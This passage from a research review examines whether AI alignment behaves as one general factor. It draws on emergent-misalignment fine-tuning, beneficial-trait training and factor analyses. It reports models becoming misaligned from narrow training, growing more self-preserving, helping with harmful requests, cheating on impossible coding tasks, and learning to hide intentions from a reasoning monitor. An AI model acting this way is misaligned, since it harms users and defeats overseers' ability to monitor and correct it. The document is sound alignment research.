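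They then took the version of Olmo trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. If both kinds of training had strengthened the same internal cause of misbehaviour, removing either direction should have lowered the rate of misaligned answers.

The spread of bad behaviour was also uneven. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, questions whose activations were further from the training data produced less misalignment, with an average correlation of −0.73. Li, Dai and colleagues averaged the answers in groups of up to 20, which makes this correlation stronger than it would be for single questions. Rewriting the training examples in another format without changing their content, such as turning medical advice into code, cut misalignment by about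 half. These results fit overlapping components better than one disposition that affects everything equally.

In a 2025 draft on the forum LessWrong, Hunter goes further and concludes that there are several independent kinds of misalignment. Hunter compares directions from six fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Two versions trained on bad medical advice had similar directions (0.85), as did the versions trained on risky finance and dangerous sports (0.75). The average medical direction was 100.2° from the average direction of the two versions trained on profanity and malicious answers. Unrelated directions would be 90° apart.

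Nearly unrelated directions are normal in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so they don't show that the resulting behaviours are unrelated. The profanity and malicious directions were 57 to 64% effective at inducing misalignment in the finance, sports and medical models, while directions from those models were only 12 to 15% effective in the profanity and malicious models. The draft also reports a dominant shared component, which is hard to reconcile with complete independence. The groups also partly match who trained the models, since Hunter trained both the profanity and the malicious model, while another team trained the finance, sports and one of the medical models. The draft therefore shows that different training can leave different traces inside a model, but it is weak evidence against a common factor in behaviour.

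Small details of the data can also mislead. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, largely because of a difference in the length of the training answers. After equalising the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

### Beneficial training that spreads

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether good behaviour also spreads. They wrote conversations covering 15 beneficial traits, including truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction, in 12 domains such as health, law and engineering. They trained one model only on ordinary reinforcement learning data. For a second model, trained with the same amount of computation, they replaced 5% of that data with these conversations and rewarded the beneficial behaviour.

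The second model scored higher on 44 of 53 other alignment, safety and health tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty tests showed a statistically significant improvement and three showed a significant decline. In another run, the 5% consisted only of health conversations, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 14% to 40%.

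Seven of ten representative tests improved significantly with the beneficial rewards. None did in the control run, which used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. The reward therefore caused the improvement, rather than the topics of the conversations.

More refusals explain only part of the gain. The refusal rate on the alignment tests rose from 13% to 24%, but when Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only questions that both models answered, scores still rose on 19 of 20 tests. Improved general ability is harder to rule out as an explanation, because scores also rose by 4.7 percentage points on GPQA and by 7.1 points on a software engineering test.

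This is strong evidence that good behaviour in different domains is connected, but it can't show that a single disposition connects it, because the researchers trained many traits together. The health-only run limited the subject matter but not the traits, so a model that learned honesty about medicine may have applied it to coding. Researchers would have to reward honesty alone to test whether it spreads to fairness. The reported error bars reflect variation between test questions, so they don't show how much a second training run would differ.

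Training effects spread much more broadly than the average correlation of 0.11 among OpenAI's released models would suggest. Correlations among released models can therefore underestimate or overestimate how broadly training effects will spread.

### Training one trait at a time

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, came closest to the experiment that the four explanations require. They tried to increase 24 traits, one at a time, in Qwen3.5-9B, its base model and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They used up to four methods on each model: an instruction, eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 example answers, and reinforcement learning with a judge's score as the reward. Of 240 runs, 216 clearly increased the intended trait.

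Other traits typically changed by about a quarter as much as the intended one, up or down. This figure ignores the sign of each change and includes noise, so its closeness to the 0.24 in the earlier example doesn't favour that explanation. The pattern of changes is more informative. With fine-tuning, the effect of trait A on trait B hardly predicted the effect of B on A (a correlation of 0.18). Either a single disposition with similar loadings or overlapping components would make the two effects similar. With reinforcement learning the correlation was 0.56, so the structure depends partly on the training method.

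Fine-tuning for cooperation made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests, and training them to claim sentience increased self-preservation. If alignment were a single disposition, training a good trait shouldn't make a model worse in other ways.

Hunter, Terry and colleagues also ran a factor analysis on 19 of the traits, using 73 to 89 altered versions of each model. This is within-model structure, because every row of a score matrix started from the same model. Three factors explained about half of the variance:

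- narcissism, claims of superintelligence, appetite for risk, power-seeking and sycophancy
- agreeableness and care for users, as opposed to punitiveness and spite
- honesty and humility, cooperation and rule-based ethics

The factors were very similar in all three models, with loadings that matched at 0.92 or better on a scale where 1 means identical. But the models shared the same training examples and judge, and one was descended from another, so they are not three independent confirmations. The rotation forced the factors to be uncorrelated, so the analysis couldn't reveal a broader factor behind them. The analysis also left out compliance with harmful requests.

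Self-preservation had a loading near zero on all three factors, much as it did on Petrova and Burden's component. Yet training on harmless traits increased self-preservation more often than it increased any other worrying trait. A trait can therefore have almost no loading on a factor and still change a great deal when a developer trains something else.

A less obvious problem is drift, the change that occurs whichever trait the researchers train. The average effect of the other fine-tuning runs predicted a new run's effects at 0.58, without any information about the trait it targeted. In Qwen3.5-9B, drift closely followed the difference between the model and its base version (0.88), so fine-tuning seems to undo some of the original post-training. If some runs undo more of it than others, many traits will rise and fall together across runs, and a factor that looks like a disposition may only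 reflect the amount of drift. The researchers subtracted each method's average change before extracting factors, which removes the average drift but not differences in its strength between runs.

They also trained three copies of each model on examples meant to have no effect on any trait. The changes in these copies partly matched the direction of the drift (a correlation of 0.46). Any study of spreading effects needs a control like this, because comparing a trained model only with its untrained original would count drift as an effect of the trait.

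### A population designed for the purpose

A stronger study would train many models from one base model and vary the possible causes independently. For example, researchers could use four sets of ordinary training data and four safety treatments: none, honesty only, refusal only, and both. Training every combination with three random seeds, which change things like the order of the examples, would produce 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 models.

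Half of the models would have honesty training and half would not, with refusal training and data balanced between the halves. The difference in refusal scores between the halves would be the effect of honesty training on refusal. Researchers could also check whether this effect is the same for every dataset. With 24 models in each half, they would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.8 times the spread in refusal scores between models that differ only in their seed.

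If, among models with the same data and safety treatment but different random seeds, the more honest ones also refuse more, developer effort can't be the reason. The 16 groups of three would provide about as much information about that correlation as 33 independent models. Every model has the same known ancestry, so no correction for it is necessary.

The researchers would decide how strongly to train each property, so they would also determine how much of the variance the first component explains. If every safety treatment improved both honesty and refusal, they would recreate the developers' effort on a small scale and find a general factor they had built themselves. The effects of separate treatments are therefore more useful than the factor's size.

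The results would also apply to only one base model, and the choice of base model can matter a lot. Jin and colleagues found that instruction training improved mathematics in Qwen but not in Gemma. Repeating the design on several base models would help, but the cost would probably limit it to small models, and behaviours may be related differently in larger ones.

Existing sets of models have some of these features. The 216 successful runs by Hunter, Terry and colleagues separate the traits and compare methods, but they used one seed per run. Jagadeesh and colleagues' runs vary the domain and the reward in a much more realistic training process, but there are only a handful. The hundreds of public descendants of Qwen2.5-14B have a known ancestor, but their makers chose data and methods for their own purposes, so the causes remain confounded.

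### The search for low-dimensional structure

*Thousand-dimensional structure*, a 2026 research plan from Resolution by David Africa and Geoffrey Irving, would make such experiments part of a broader theory. It starts from the premise that models learn from text in which behaviours occur together. For example, a person who writes malicious code may be malicious in other ways, so a model that predicts text well will learn the connection. Later training that rewards one behaviour can then strengthen the whole group it belongs to.

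Africa and Irving hope for something like a thousand dimensions, and they reject the idea of a single one from good to evil. A thousand would still be far fewer than a model's trillions of parameters. If developers could find those dimensions, they might be able to make a model safe with less training data, and with less accurate data.

Ordinary comparisons between models can't test this, since two dozen models give at most 23 components. Even if one component dominates, it may only be the dimension on which the released models happened to differ most, while hundreds of others stayed nearly constant. Researchers would have to vary those other dimensions deliberately or measure them inside the models.

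The main worry in the plan is that training on the known dimensions will push bad behaviour into others. For example, training a model to satisfy a monitor that reads its written reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions while still cheating. Scores on every trained property could then improve together while behaviour outside the tests got worse. A factor analysis would then show a stronger general factor of alignment despite the worse behaviour. Researchers can partly guard against this by keeping some tests out of training.

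To understand when this happens, Africa and Irving propose simplified networks whose training they can calculate exactly or simulate. One version would track a thousand known dimensions and another thousand into which bad behaviour could move. They want a single theory to explain emergent misalignment, the transfer of traits through seemingly unrelated data, and why the order of training matters. They also expect the structure to change as models surpass human ability, since the original connections come from text about human behaviour. A factor that is real in today's models may therefore not exist in later ones.
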